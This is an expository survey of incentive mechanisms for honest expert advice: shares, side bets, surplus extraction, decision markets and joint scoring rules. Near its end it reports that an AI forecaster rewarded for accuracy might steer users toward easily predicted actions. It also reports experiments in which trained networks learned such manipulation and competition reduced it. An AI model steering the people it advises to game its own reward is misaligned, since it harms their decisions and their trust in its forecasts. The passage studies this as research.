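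That seems right for a principal who knows little about her experts. To tailor a formula to their possible signals, she would have to know what those signals were, and the damaged part shows how overlooking a single possibility can lead to bad advice. Ruling out a few absurd beliefs also gives her little freedom, because the inequality above must still hold for every pair of remaining beliefs. The exception is more useful when everyone knows that one expert has the final say, as a safety inspector might.

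The assumption that the experts interpret the evidence in the same way may be harder to satisfy. Suppose the first expert wrongly believes that the machine needs one part of each kind. He wants the principal to choose A when the parts differ, and he can get this by flipping his signal and plan. The principal's average then falls to 3, even though the expert has a positive share and wants the company to succeed. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts*, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe common-knowledge assumptions like this as only approximately realistic, but necessary for standard game theory to determine what the experts will do.

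## What does paying experts to predict each other's reports add?

With fixed shares, no expert gains by misleading the principal, but he may lose nothing by being careless about his signal. The principal can therefore also ask each expert for a *prediction report*, which gives his probability for each possible report from the others. She pays him according to what the others actually report.

The predictions can be useful in themselves. In the coin example, the principal could not tell from two forecasts of 5/9 whether the experts had watched the same flip. If the experts know, she can find out by asking each of them how likely it is that the other saw heads. They answer 5/9 if they watched different flips and 100% if they watched the same one.

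Economists who study auctions and public projects use such payments for another purpose, to outweigh a person's private reasons to lie.

### Why these predictions do not distort advice

In an earlier example, a small bonus for forecasting the outcome led an adviser to prefer a safe action worth 9.99 to a gamble worth 10. Suppose the principal instead pays the same bonus, a tenth of a quadratic score, for predicting a colleague's signal. The adviser thinks his colleague saw one signal with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. An honest prediction adds 0.052 to his expected payment whichever action he recommends, because the action cannot change what his colleague saw. He therefore recommends the gamble, which gives him an expected payment of 10.052, compared with 10.042 for the safe action. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the principal can use any strictly proper rule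 for these predictions.

If the colleague reports only after seeing the results of the action, the action can affect his report, so the adviser again has a reason to recommend whichever action makes that report most predictable.

### Shares that pay only after a given report

The principal can also sell *conditional shares*, which pay an amount equal to her utility if the other experts report a particular signal and nothing otherwise.

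In the machine example, an expert who saw a metric part wants to assemble the machine if the other part is metric, which yields 10, and to buy a finished machine if the other part is imperial, which yields 6. He thinks the two cases are equally likely, so a share that pays only if his colleague reports "metric" is worth 5 to him, and one that pays only if his colleague reports "imperial" is worth 3. For an expert who saw an imperial part, the first share is worth 3 and the second is worth 5.

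If the principal sells both kinds of share at rising prices, she can infer these values, and therefore which part he saw, from how many of each the expert buys. She could learn nothing about the part from his purchases of ordinary shares alone, because an ordinary share is worth 8 to him in either case.

### A rule that pays for both

Oesterheld and Conitzer combine predictions and conditional shares in a quadratic rule, for cases in which all values are positive. For each signal $e$ that the others might report, the expert states its probability $\hat q_e$ and the value $\hat\mu_e$ of a share that pays only after that signal. If the others report $e$ and the principal obtains utility $y$, he receives

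$$s=\hat q_e+\hat\mu_e\,y-\tfrac12\sum_{e'}\big(\hat q_{e'}^2+\hat\mu_{e'}^2\big).$$

If his true beliefs are $q$ and $\mu$, his expected payment is

$$\tfrac12\sum_{e}\big(q_e^2+\mu_e^2\big)-\tfrac12\sum_{e}\big[(\hat q_e-q_e)^2+(\hat\mu_e-\mu_e)^2\big].$$

His reports appear only in the second sum, so he does best to make it zero by reporting honestly.

Suppose an expert believes that his colleague saw signal 1 with probability 0.6 and signal 2 with probability 0.4. The action he recommends is worth 10 after signal 1 and 5 after signal 2. The conditional shares are then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 and 0.4 × 5 = 2, and he should report these values. The principal can recover the action's value after signal 1 by dividing 6 by 0.6, which gives 10.

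If he reports honestly, he earns ½(0.36 + 0.16 + 36 + 4) = 20.26 on average. He receives 40.34 if the colleague reports signal 1 and the action yields 10, but owes 9.86 if the colleague reports signal 2 and the action yields 5.

| What the expert does | Expected payment |
|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 20.26 |
| Reports 8 instead of 6 for the first share | 18.26 |
| Reports probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 | 20.22 |
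| Recommends an action worth only 8 after signal 1, and values it correctly | 13.78 |

A false prediction costs him only 0.04 here, because probabilities are small compared with the utilities. The principal can multiply the part of the payment that concerns probabilities by 100, which raises the cost to 4 and leaves the expert's other incentives unchanged.

### The full class of payments

With one expert and no evidence of her own, the principal could choose any convex curve over a single number, the expected utility, as long as it never sloped downwards. Now she can choose a convex surface $F$ over all the probabilities and all the conditional values. The payment is again the height of the tangent at the expert's report:

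$$s=F(\hat q,\hat\mu)+\sum_{e'}a_{e'}\big(\mathbf 1_{e'}-\hat q_{e'}\big)+\sum_{e'}b_{e'}\big(y\,\mathbf 1_{e'}-\hat\mu_{e'}\big).$$

Here $\mathbf 1_{e'}$ equals 1 if the others report $e'$ and 0 otherwise, and $a_{e'}$ and $b_{e'}$ are the slopes of $F$ at the report, in the direction of each probability and each value. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every proper rule has this form, except in some extreme cases, such as when an action is certain to give the best possible outcome.

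If $F$ depends only on the probabilities, the payment is an ordinary proper scoring rule for the others' reports. If $F$ is linear and increases with the values, the expert owns a fixed number of each conditional share. The quadratic rule above results when $F$ is half the sum of the squares of all the reported numbers.

The expert in effect holds $b_{e'}$ conditional shares and $a_{e'}$ simple bets that each pay 1 if the others report $e'$. As before, the number of shares cannot be negative, but the number of simple bets can be. He can safely bet against a signal because he cannot change what his colleagues see.

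The principal also has to price the different assets together. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe the expert as a trader who buys and sells both shares and bets, at prices that rise with his holdings. The total price of a portfolio must not depend on the order in which he buys the assets in it. Otherwise he could buy in one order, sell in another, and make money without knowing anything.

The earlier limit on outcome predictions now applies to each signal separately. The principal can strictly incentivize honest reports of only the recommended action's expected utility given that signal.

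### Outweighing a reason to lie

So far the experts have cared only about their payments. Suppose instead that a dealer in finished machines promises to pay the first expert 1 if the company buys a machine. The two parts often come from the same supplier, so they match with probability 0.8. The experts report only their signals, and the principal works out the best action herself.

If the first expert owns a 10% share and reports honestly, he expects 0.92 from the share and 0.20 from the dealer. If he reports the wrong kind of part, the company usually buys a finished machine when it should not, and he expects 0.48 from the share and 0.80 from the dealer. He therefore lies, because lying raises his expected total from 1.12 to 1.28.

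The principal can stop this with a *side bet*, a payment for predicting the others' reports that she adds to whatever else the expert gains. As in peer prediction, she turns his report into a forecast of the second expert's signal and scores it by the quadratic rule. If he reports honestly, the forecast correctly gives a matching part probability 0.8. If he lies, it gives 0.2 instead, and he loses 0.6² = 0.36 on average from the side bet, more than the 0.16 he gains by lying.

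A side bet gives the expert an incentive to report his signal honestly, but it doesn't influence his recommendation. If the principal relied on his plan, he could report the part honestly, win the bet, and still submit a plan that always names the finished machine. She needs shares to influence that choice.

Suppose an expert can gain at most $M$ by lying, and every lie lowers his expected score by at least $L$. If the principal multiplies the score by any number greater than $M/L$, honesty is his best reply. She doesn't have to know his exact motives, only an upper limit on his gain from lying. By contrast, Boutilier's compensation scheme in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* requires her to know how much he gains from each decision. If she knows this only roughly, she can still limit his misreporting by choosing a more strongly curved rule.

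In the product-rating example, an expert who saw l loses 0.069 on average by falsely reporting h. If the seller offers him 1 for a good review, the principal has to multiply the score by about 14.5 to offset the offer. In the restaurant example, where the evidence is weaker, the principal has to multiply it by about 160 to offset the same offer.

### Where side bets come from

The method grew out of work on public decisions, such as whether to build a bridge that people value differently. If each person's preferences depend only on his own information, the principal can make honesty a dominant strategy by paying each person an amount equal to the others' benefit from the decision. But these payments generally don't add up to zero, so someone has to cover the difference.

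D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's *Incentives and Incomplete Information* avoids the budget problem by requiring only that honest reporting be an equilibrium and by placing a condition on people's beliefs about one another. Their *Bayesian incentive compatible beliefs* (1982) extends the result beyond finite sets of types, where a person's *type* is everything he privately knows, including his own preferences. The condition is met, for example, if at least one person's beliefs about the others do not depend on his own type.

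The problem is harder when one person's information affects what others want. Pratt, Zeckhauser and Johnson (1990), in *Efficiency Despite Mutually Payoff-Relevant Private Information*, proved that suitable payments exist if what the principal learns depends, "however slightly", on every relevant piece of private information. This can hold even if she learns only the other people's messages.

This covers finite sets of types, where every lie costs at least some fixed amount. *Mechanism design with multidimensional, continuous types and interdependent valuations* (Miller, Pratt and colleagues, 2007) covers types that vary continuously, so a lie can be arbitrarily small.

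Suppose an expert who shades his report by $d$ moves the belief it implies by $d$. He loses $d^2$ under the quadratic rule but gains $d$ in some other way. If the score is multiplied by $k$, his net gain is $d-kd^2$, which is largest at $d=1/(2k)$. His best lie is therefore 0.01 with a multiplier of 50 and 0.001 with a multiplier of 500, but no multiplier reduces it to zero. Miller, Pratt and colleagues prove that, with at least three people and somewhat stronger conditions on their beliefs, there is an equilibrium in which everyone is as close to honest as the principal likes and the payments still sum to zero.

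### Bets that cost nothing on average

Scaling up an ordinary score can be expensive. In the product-rating example, the principal can achieve the same effect as the scaled-up score by paying each expert about 4.1 if both report h and 6.9 if both report l. An honest expert then expects about 2.9 after seeing h and 3.2 after seeing l, so the principal pays each expert roughly 3 to offset an incentive of 1 to misreport.

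She could charge everyone an entry fee, but no single fee fits both signals exactly. If she charges 2.9, an expert who saw l keeps 0.3. If she charges 3.2, one who saw h would rather stay away. She can do better by designing a separate bet for each report:

| | Reference expert reports h | Reference expert reports l | Average if he saw h | Average if he saw l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reports h | 1.64 | −4.05 | 0 | −1 |
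| Expert reports l | −2.64 | 3.05 | −1 | 0 |

An honest expert breaks even on average, whatever he saw, and a liar loses 1. If the principal makes the bets slightly larger, they outweigh the seller's offer and cost the principal nothing on average.

*Elicitability* (2025) explains that Crémer and McLean avoided a standard quadratic score because it gives the designer little control over what each type expects to pay. They needed that control because the seller in their model wanted to capture the buyers' profits as well as get honest reports.

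### Crémer and McLean's result

Buyers who know more than the seller usually keep some of the gains from trade. A buyer who values a painting at 20 may get it for 10 if nobody else wants it much. *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist* (Crémer and McLean, 1985) gives conditions under which a seller can take all of these gains when the buyers' information is related, with honesty as an ex post equilibrium. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Crémer and McLean, 1988) determines exactly when a seller can do this in auctions, both with dominant strategies and with a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

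Suppose two bidders each value a painting at 10 or 20, with equal probability, and their values match with probability 0.8. The seller breaks ties at random and otherwise gives the painting to the higher bidder, and the winner pays the lower bid. Bidding honestly is a dominant strategy, because a bidder's own bid affects whether he wins but not the price he pays if he does.

A bidder who values the painting at 20 makes a profit of 10 if his rival values it at 10. He assigns this a probability of 0.2, so his expected profit is 2. A bidder who values it at 10 never makes a profit.

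The seller adds a side bet in which each bidder pays 2.67 if his rival bids 20 and receives 0.67 if his rival bids 10. A bidder who values the painting at 20 thinks there is a 0.8 chance that his rival does too, so he expects to pay 0.8 × 2.67 − 0.2 × 0.67 = 2, which is his whole expected profit from the auction. A bidder who values it at 10 expects to pay 0.2 × 2.67 − 0.8 × 0.67 = 0. Both expect to break even, so they are just willing to take part. A bidder's own bid doesn't affect his side bet, so honest bidding is still a dominant strategy. The seller's average revenue rises from 14 to 16, which is the average value of the painting to whoever values it most.

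The general condition is that no type's beliefs about the others are a weighted average of other types' beliefs. Suppose a middle type's beliefs lie halfway between those of a low type and a high type. Any bet then costs the middle type the average of what it costs the other two. If his profit is less than the average of theirs, a bet that takes exactly his profit must take less than the full profit from at least one of them. That type would choose this bet and keep some of his profit.

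*Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019) notes that, when there are finitely many types, one can construct each type's bet from a plane that separates that type's beliefs from those of the others. McAfee and Reny showed in 1992 that, with infinitely many types, a similar condition lets the seller make each buyer's surplus arbitrarily small, though not always zero.

### How large the bets become

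Many economists find the result hard to believe. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) reports that they often treat it as a criticism of the model behind it. In practice, sellers do not take every buyer's entire profit, and weakly related information should not make it so easy to do so.

In the painting example, the side bets grow quickly as the relation between the bidders' values weakens:

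| Chance that the values match | Bidder pays if rival bids 20 | Bidder receives if rival bids 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 12 | 8 |
| 51% | 125 | 120 |

If the chance of a match is 51%, a bidder may lose 125 on the side bet, even though the painting is worth at most 20 to him. At 50%, no such bet exists because both types have the same beliefs.

Few people would accept that risk, and many could not pay. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) credits Robert with showing that full extraction fails if bidders dislike risk or have limited liability (a cap on what they can lose). Risk can matter even when the bets are much smaller. In the product-rating example, an expert who saw h and values a payment $s$ at $-e^{-s}$ would give up about 2.8 to avoid the bet that pays 1.64 or costs 4.05. Compensating him for this would cost the principal more than the seller's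 offer of 1.

These objections matter more for a seller who wants all the profit than for a principal who only wants honest reports. With the prizes of 4.1 and 6.9 for agreement, an expert never has to pay anything. If experts have no money to lose, the principal has to leave them with about 3 on average, but she still gets honest reviews as long as they care only about their average payment.

The bets can also be small if no expert has much influence. *Informational Size and Incentive Compatibility* (McLean and Postlewaite, 1999) gives an example with three sellers who each own one unit of a good. The good is worth 20 to them in one state of the world and 4 in the other, and each seller receives a private signal about the state. They all want to claim that the good is worth 20, since the price will then be higher.

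The principal estimates the state by majority vote. A seller receives 22 if the majority reports the high state and he agrees, and 21 if he disagrees. If the majority reports the low state, he receives 6 if he agrees and 5 if he disagrees. The side bet on agreeing with the majority is worth only 1, although a lie that changes the majority from low to high raises the price by 16.

A seller's lie can change the estimate only if the other two sellers disagree with each other. If each signal is correct with probability 0.99, this happens about 2% of the time. A seller with a low signal then gains about 0.32 on average by lying about it, but loses about 0.96 by disagreeing with the likely majority, so he does better to be honest. If signals are correct only 95% of the time, the other two disagree in 9.5% of cases, and he earns more by lying. With these payments, honesty is the better choice only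 if signals are correct at least about 97% of the time, though the principal could lower this threshold by making the side bet larger.

### What the designer and the experts must know

To compute the bets in the painting example, the seller must know how likely the bidders' values are to match, and the bidders must share her belief. If she designs the bet for 80% but the true figure is 60%, a bidder who values the painting at 10 expects to lose 0.67 and will not take part.

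*Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* gives a partial answer. If the seller knows that the true distribution is one of a finite number of candidates, she can use samples from it instead of knowing it exactly. The buyers still have to know the distribution.

*Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) studies what happens when each type may hold any of several beliefs. If the seller wants a bet to cost a bidder the same on average whether he thinks the chance of a high rival bid is 70%, 80% or 90%, the bet must cost the same whatever the rival bids. It is then a fixed fee, which cannot separate one type from another. The seller has more bets to choose from if a bet only has to cost each type at least a certain amount on average.

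*Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) considers a planner who does not know the distribution and does not mind the cost. The planner uses proper scoring rules to pay people for predicting summary statistics of the others' reports. The payments are meant to motivate people to acquire relevant information, and the planner does not try to infer their preferences from the predictions. The Bayesian truth serum also uses prediction reports to work without a known prior.

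### When beliefs do not reveal preferences

Zvika Neeman's objection applies even if everyone knows the distribution and can afford the bets. Suppose two types of bidder both believe that their rival will bid 20 with probability 0.8, but one values the painting at 20 and the other at 30. Any bet on the rival's bid is worth the same to both types, so the seller cannot use it to take more from the one who values the painting at 30.

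In Crémer and McLean's model, such pairs of types arise only by coincidence, because the number of types is fixed and almost every prior gives each type different beliefs. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, argue that this depends on which priors one considers. If the family of possible priors also includes their mixtures, full extraction is rarely possible, because mixing a prior that contains such a pair with one that does not produces a prior that still contains it.

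The objection is serious for a seller, who wants to learn exactly how much each buyer would pay, but it matters less to a principal who wants evidence. A reviewer with an offer from the seller and one without may hold the same beliefs about the next reviewer, so a side bet cannot reveal who has the offer. The bet only has to make lying cost each of them more than the largest offer they might have, which is possible as long as good and bad experiences lead to different beliefs about the next review. If the principal also has to know the reviewers' preferences, for example to decide whether a project is worth its cost to them, the bet may not be enough.

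### Collusion

Side bets can also give experts a new reason to collude. In the table of zero-cost bets, an honest expert breaks even on average. But if two experts scored against each other agree to always report h, each wins 1.64 every time and can also accept the seller's offer. Neither would gain by breaking the agreement, because an expert who reports l when the other reports h loses 2.64.

D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1982) interpret their condition on beliefs as ruling out any joint plan the players could make against the mechanism before they know what the mechanism is and before they learn their own types. This is a reason to expect that suitable payments exist, but the condition does not stop two reviewers from agreeing on their answers after the principal has announced the payments.

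A principal can get a stronger guarantee if she has some evidence of her own. *Efficient Design with Multidimensional, Continuous Types, and Interdependent Valuations* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2004) studies groups of at least three people and a principal who receives a signal related to their information. If people's possible gains from the decision are bounded, she can choose balanced payments that make any strategy far from honesty worse than some nearly honest one, whatever the others do.

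In the product-rating example, she could try the product herself, keep the result secret, and score every expert against it. An expert who saw l and reports h then loses 1 on average, even if all the others have agreed to report h. She can make the bet large enough to outweigh any offer from the seller. The experts gain nothing by coordinating their reports unless they pool their signals to predict her result better.

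## Can competition or random choice reveal more than an expected value?

Even with conditional shares and side bets, the principal learns only the expected utility of the recommended action, given each combination of the other experts' signals. She may also want to know how likely the action is to fail, so she can insure against failure, or how the rejected actions would have turned out. She can learn some of this if she chooses partly at random, makes equally informed experts compete, or lets only one expert influence her choice.

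### Markets that forecast every action

In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*. The principal opens a separate forecast for each action, and experts take turns changing the forecasts. When the market closes, she takes the action with the best forecast and observes its outcome. She then uses a proper scoring rule to pay each expert for how much he improved the forecast for that action, and cancels the payments for all other actions.

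Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, describe a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. Suppose the last expert to trade believes the right figures are 70% for A and 80% for B. If he reports them, the manager hires B, and he earns nothing because he did not improve the forecast for B. If he claims that B has only a 69% chance, the manager hires A. Under the quadratic rule, he then expects to earn 0.01 for correcting the forecast for A, and he loses nothing for lying about B because the manager cancels the payments for B.

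An expert can profit from steering the principal towards an action that he knows the market has overrated. In an energy example from Chen and colleagues (2014), the market gives solar power a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert agrees about wind but puts solar at only 1/3. If he is honest, the company invests in wind and he earns nothing. If he says that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and he expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

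Othman and Sandholm's 2010 impossibility result applies to these markets. If the principal always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make honesty about every action strictly best, because she can never check the forecasts for the actions she rejects. Chen and colleagues use this argument to extend the result to every decision rule that gives some action zero probability, even if it randomises among the others. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes using such markets for real decisions as a hard problem.

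### Choosing at random

The remedy in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* is to give every action some chance, and to divide the score by that chance. Suppose the principal takes action $a$ with probability $d_a$ and observes outcome $o$. A forecast $P_a$ for that action then scores $s(P_a,o)/d_a$, where $s$ is any strictly proper rule. The expected score is

$$\sum_a d_a\cdot\frac{1}{d_a}\,\mathbb{E}[s(P_a,o)\mid a]\;=\;\sum_a \mathbb{E}[s(P_a,o)\mid a].$$

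The probabilities cancel, so an expert's expected payment is the same as if the principal could try every action and score every forecast. He cannot gain by influencing her choice, and he does best by reporting honestly on each action.

Suppose the manager hires the developer with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. The last expert's expected payments are now:

| Last expert's report | Manager always hires the favourite | Manager chooses at random and scales the scores |
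|---|---|---|
| Honest: 70% for A, 80% for B | 0 | 0.010 |
| Disparages B: 70% for A, 69% for B | 0.010 | −0.002 |

In the right-hand column, the expert earns 0.01 for his forecast of A whether or not A is the favourite. Lying about B reduces his earnings by about 0.012, because the manager may hire B and score that forecast.

Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions the assistant is unlikely to pick, unless those questions count for correspondingly more when picked.

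As in an ordinary prediction market, this makes honesty best only for an expert who considers only his current forecast. If he can trade again, he may mislead the others now and profit from correcting them later. When experts' signals about one action give no information about the other actions, known results on prediction markets imply that the forecasts eventually reflect everything the experts know. The 2014 paper left open whether this also holds when the signals overlap.

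The method's drawback is that its payments are large and rare. An action with a 5% chance of being drawn needs its scores multiplied by 20. If A is such an action and the manager draws it, the expert who raised his forecast for A from 60% to 70% gains 1.4 if A finishes on time and loses 2.6 if it doesn't. His average gain over all draws is only 0.01.

The principal's largest possible loss also grows without limit as the smallest probability of hiring either developer approaches zero. Suppose the market opened at 50% for both developers and closed at 70% for A and 80% for B. Before any scaling, the most she could owe is 0.16 if she hires A and 0.21 if she hires B. With a budget of 2, she must hire A with a probability of at least 0.16/2, or 8%, so she can hire B at most 92% of the time. With a budget of 20, she can hire B up to 99.2% of the time.

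*Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that passes the principal's risk to a third party. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how experts could trade securities instead of reporting forecasts. The expected payoffs are the same, though the actual payoffs may be spread differently.

It may be harder to convince the experts that the principal will obey the draw. Chen and colleagues concede that it is not credible that a manager would hire a slower developer because of a random number. If the experts expect her to ignore the draw, they see no real chance that A will be hired and have no reason to be honest about A. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) likewise describes the method as working exactly when the decision maker commits to giving every action a chance.

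She does not have to announce the probabilities in advance. The experts only need to be sure that every action has some chance of being chosen and that she will scale the scores to match. But she has to know the probabilities when she pays. Boeken and colleagues note that if she must estimate them, it is unclear whether any estimate would preserve the incentive.

How much she loses by choosing at random depends on the alternatives. Hiring A 8% of the time lowers the chance of an on-time project only from 80% to 79.2%, but few principals would accept even a small chance of a disastrous action. The method seems best suited to recurring decisions, where trying inferior actions is useful in itself. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated such a system, in which software agents with separate information learn from these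 payments.

### Competition between equally informed experts

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) scores the experts against one another instead of having the principal randomise the choice. The paper is motivated by the possible use of AI systems as forecasters, since a system rewarded for accuracy might steer its users towards whatever is easiest to predict. The theory applies to experts of any kind.

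At least two experts forecast the outcome of every action, and all of them know the true probabilities. If their forecasts for an action differ, the principal believes the one she likes better. She then takes the action that looks best. With two experts, each receives his own score for that action minus the other's:

$$S_1=s(p_{1,a},o)-s(p_{2,a},o),\qquad S_2=-S_1 .$$

With more than two, each expert's score is compared with the average of the others' scores. Either way, the payments add up to zero.

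In the earlier example, project A succeeds with probability 0.5 and project B with probability 0.1. An expert paid by the quadratic rule alone wants the principal to fund B, because its outcome is easier to predict. When two honest experts compete, each expects to earn zero whichever project the principal funds, because an easier forecast raises both scores equally. If one expert says that A has no chance, the principal believes the other and funds A, and the liar expects to lose 0.25. If he instead claims that B has a 60% chance, the principal funds B, and he again expects to lose 0.25.

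Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium. Hudson also proves that in every equilibrium the principal takes the best action and all the experts forecast its outcome honestly. With two experts, the reasoning is as follows:

1. Each expert could copy the other's forecasts and score exactly zero. In equilibrium neither can expect less than that, and because the payments add up to zero, neither can expect more.
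2. Suppose a forecast makes some action look better than the best action really is. The principal then takes an overrated action. The expert who did not give the most optimistic forecast for it could forecast it honestly without changing her choice. He would then expect a positive payment, which step 1 rules out.
3. Suppose instead that one expert underrates the best action. The other could forecast it honestly. Nothing looks better, by step 2, so the principal would take it, and he would again expect a positive payment.

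Forecasts for rejected actions do not affect the payments, but equilibrium limits how wrong they can be. Suppose B's true chance is 45% and one expert reports 35%. The other could report slightly more than 50%, so that the principal funds B. His forecast would be off by about 5 percentage points and his colleague's by 10, so he would expect to win about 0.0075. Neither expert can therefore report less than 40% for B in equilibrium.

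It matters that the principal believes the more optimistic forecast. If she believed the more pessimistic one, both experts could say that A has no chance, and neither could get A funded by being the only one to tell the truth. Averaging the forecasts works with two experts if she maximises expected utility, but it can fail with more. Suppose A has a 50% chance and B a 40% chance, and ten experts all report B correctly but say that A has no chance. By changing his report, one expert can raise A's average to at most 10% and lower B's to at least 36%, so the principal still funds B. She can avoid this by following the forecasts of one expert picked at random, since any of them could then gain by telling the truth about A.

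The principal can also combine competition with random choice. If she randomises only among actions she would be willing to take, she gets honest forecasts for all of those without risking a disastrous one. She could also make honesty about every action strictly best by always taking an action that the experts disagree about, if there is one. In equilibrium they never disagree, so she takes the best action. But in practice, a tiny error in one forecast could lead her to take a terrible action.

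If there are many actions, she can divide them into two groups, ask what will happen if she continues with each group, and repeat with the better one. This takes about ten rounds for a thousand actions.

### What if the experts know different things?

The assumption that all the experts have the same information is strong, since principals often consult several experts because they know different things. Suppose that in the hiring example one expert knows the true figures of 70% and 80%, while his colleague honestly reports 60% and 80%. If the manager averages their forecasts, the better-informed expert can report 49% for B. The manager then hires A, and the better-informed expert expects to win 0.01, as in the decision market.

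Believing the optimist prevents this lie but can lead the manager to hire the worse developer. Suppose the colleague honestly but wrongly gives B a 90% chance, when the true figure is 50%. Nothing the better-informed expert says about B can stop the manager from hiring B. He could get A hired only by giving A more than a 90% chance, and he would then expect to lose more than 0.03. If he is honest, he expects to win 0.16 from his colleague's mistake about B, so he reports honestly and the manager hires B.

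The colleague could account for this by forecasting what will happen *if the manager hires B*, because her choice reveals something about what the other expert knows. But then he would no longer be reporting his simple belief about B. Hudson looked for payments that would keep experts honest when they have private information, and came to doubt that any exist.

Hudson also tested competition on neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training rewarded accuracy and took into account how each forecast affected the principal's choice. Networks without a competitor became more accurate about the actions she chose but less accurate overall, and her utility soon stopped rising. When each network competed against a copy of itself, both its overall accuracy and her utility kept improving.

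Competition also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned to manipulate. When the two copies made slightly different forecasts, competition reduced it faster than removing the reward for manipulation did. However, the simulated principal chose actions at random, with better forecasts making an action more likely to be chosen. The experiments therefore did not directly test the main theorem, which assumes that the principal always takes the action that looks best.

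### Dividing the work

As in Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, a principal with two experts could instead follow one expert's recommendation and pay him a share of the utility she obtains. She would pay the other expert by an ordinary proper scoring rule to forecast the outcome of the recommended action.

In the earlier example, the gamble yields 0 or 20 with equal probability and the safe action always yields 9.99. With a 10% share, the adviser expects 1 from the gamble and 0.999 from the safe action, so he recommends the gamble. The forecaster would earn more if the principal chose the safe action, but he cannot influence the choice, so he does best to report the even chance of 0 or 20.

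The forecaster may see the recommendation before he reports. But if he forecasts every action first and the adviser relies on those forecasts, he can mislead the adviser into recommending an action that is easy to predict.

This method works even if the two experts have different information, but the forecaster's information does not improve the decision. Competition does not pool information either, since it assumes that the experts have the same information.

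### What does competition add?

Caspar Oesterheld proposed this division of work in a published exchange with Hudson about an early version of the competition. Dividing the work this way also gives the principal the best action and a full forecast of its outcome, so Oesterheld asked what advantage competition has.

Hudson replied that under competition the principal can reward experts without specifying her utility function. Oesterheld answered that shares do not require her to specify it either, because she only has to judge the one outcome she obtains, after seeing it. Under competition she has to compare whole probability distributions, which can be enormous. Experts would also have a reason to look for actions whose forecasts appeal to her, whether or not the actions are good.

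Hudson thought it safer for a person to choose after seeing the forecasts than to have a utility function written in advance determine the choice. Oesterheld pointed out that an expert paid by a decision scoring rule can also report full forecasts and let the person choose.

Oesterheld seems right when the principal can easily measure what she obtained, as a company can measure its profit. But *Joint Scoring Rules* adds that an outcome may change what the principal wants or her ability to report it honestly. An adviser paid according to the utility she reports would then gain by recommending actions that make her report a high number.

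In a discussion, Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, Hudson's co-author on the early version, identified a clearer advantage of competition, which is that it also works for principals who do not maximise expected utility. Suppose a sports promoter wants to stage whichever of three matches has the least predictable result. The favourite has a 50% chance of winning the first match and a 90% chance of winning the second, and the home team has a 10% chance of winning the third.

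No payment to a single adviser can always make him strictly prefer the even match. His expected payment is a convex function of the probability that the home team wins, so it can't be higher for an even match than for both a match with a 10% chance of a home win and one with a 90% chance. If two equally informed experts compete, the promoter can, for each match, believe whichever forecast is closer to 50%, and the proof above still applies. Oesterheld did not consider this advantage of competition very important, because maximising expected utility seemed much more plausible than the alternatives.

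## How can the principal manage without knowing what the experts believe?

A principal who never observes the outcome can use peer prediction, but only if she knows how likely each signal is and how the experts' signals are related. The experts usually know more about this than she does, so she can ask each of them for a prediction report as well as a signal, and design payments that make it a Nash equilibrium to report both honestly.

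### Why signal reports are not enough

In the earlier camera example, where the camera is good with probability 0.7, a satisfied buyer assigns probability 0.76 to another buyer being satisfied, and a dissatisfied buyer assigns 0.34.

Suppose instead that the camera has only about a 6% chance of being good. A satisfied buyer now suspects that he was lucky, and his probability that another buyer is satisfied is again 0.34. For a dissatisfied buyer, it is 0.11. Witkowski and Parkes use these two cases to show that a principal who doesn't know the prior cannot tell from a belief of 0.34 what the buyer experienced.

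The same two cases show why she cannot rely on signal reports alone. If the other buyers are honest, a buyer's expected payment for each report depends only on his beliefs about their signals. The dissatisfied buyer in the first case and the satisfied buyer in the second have the same beliefs, so the same report is best for both, and no payment formula can give both a strict reason to be honest.

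In peer prediction, the belief at which a buyer switches from one report to the other must lie between 0.34 and 0.76 in the first case and between 0.11 and 0.34 in the second, so the principal must know which case she is in. With more than two signals, a payment of this type divides the possible beliefs into one region for each report. Jurca and Faltings published an impossibility result for signal reports in 2011, and Radanovic and Faltings published another in 2013. Frongillo and Witkowski characterised payments of this type in 2017.

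### What no report can fix

Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, allow the principal to ask for any kind of report. They prove that payments that do not depend on the information structure cannot make honesty strictly best under every information structure.

The proof uses a case in which one expert has relevant information and the others have none. The others report the same way whatever the truth is, so the informed expert learns nothing about their reports from her signal. A report that is best for her after one signal is therefore also best after any other, so honesty cannot be strictly best.

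The principal can therefore do without knowledge of the prior only by assuming something about how the experts' signals are related, usually stochastic relevance.

The simplest alternative, paying experts for agreement, requires no such assumption but elicits less information. In the ESP Game, an online game from 2004, two players see the same image and score points when they type the same word. The game has produced labels for more than 100 million images. As in the coin example, such payments elicit only common knowledge, meaning what both players know, both know that both know, and so on. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a player who recognises an Iberian lynx but types "lynx" because his partner probably will not know the species. This is good enough if the principal wants ordinary labels.

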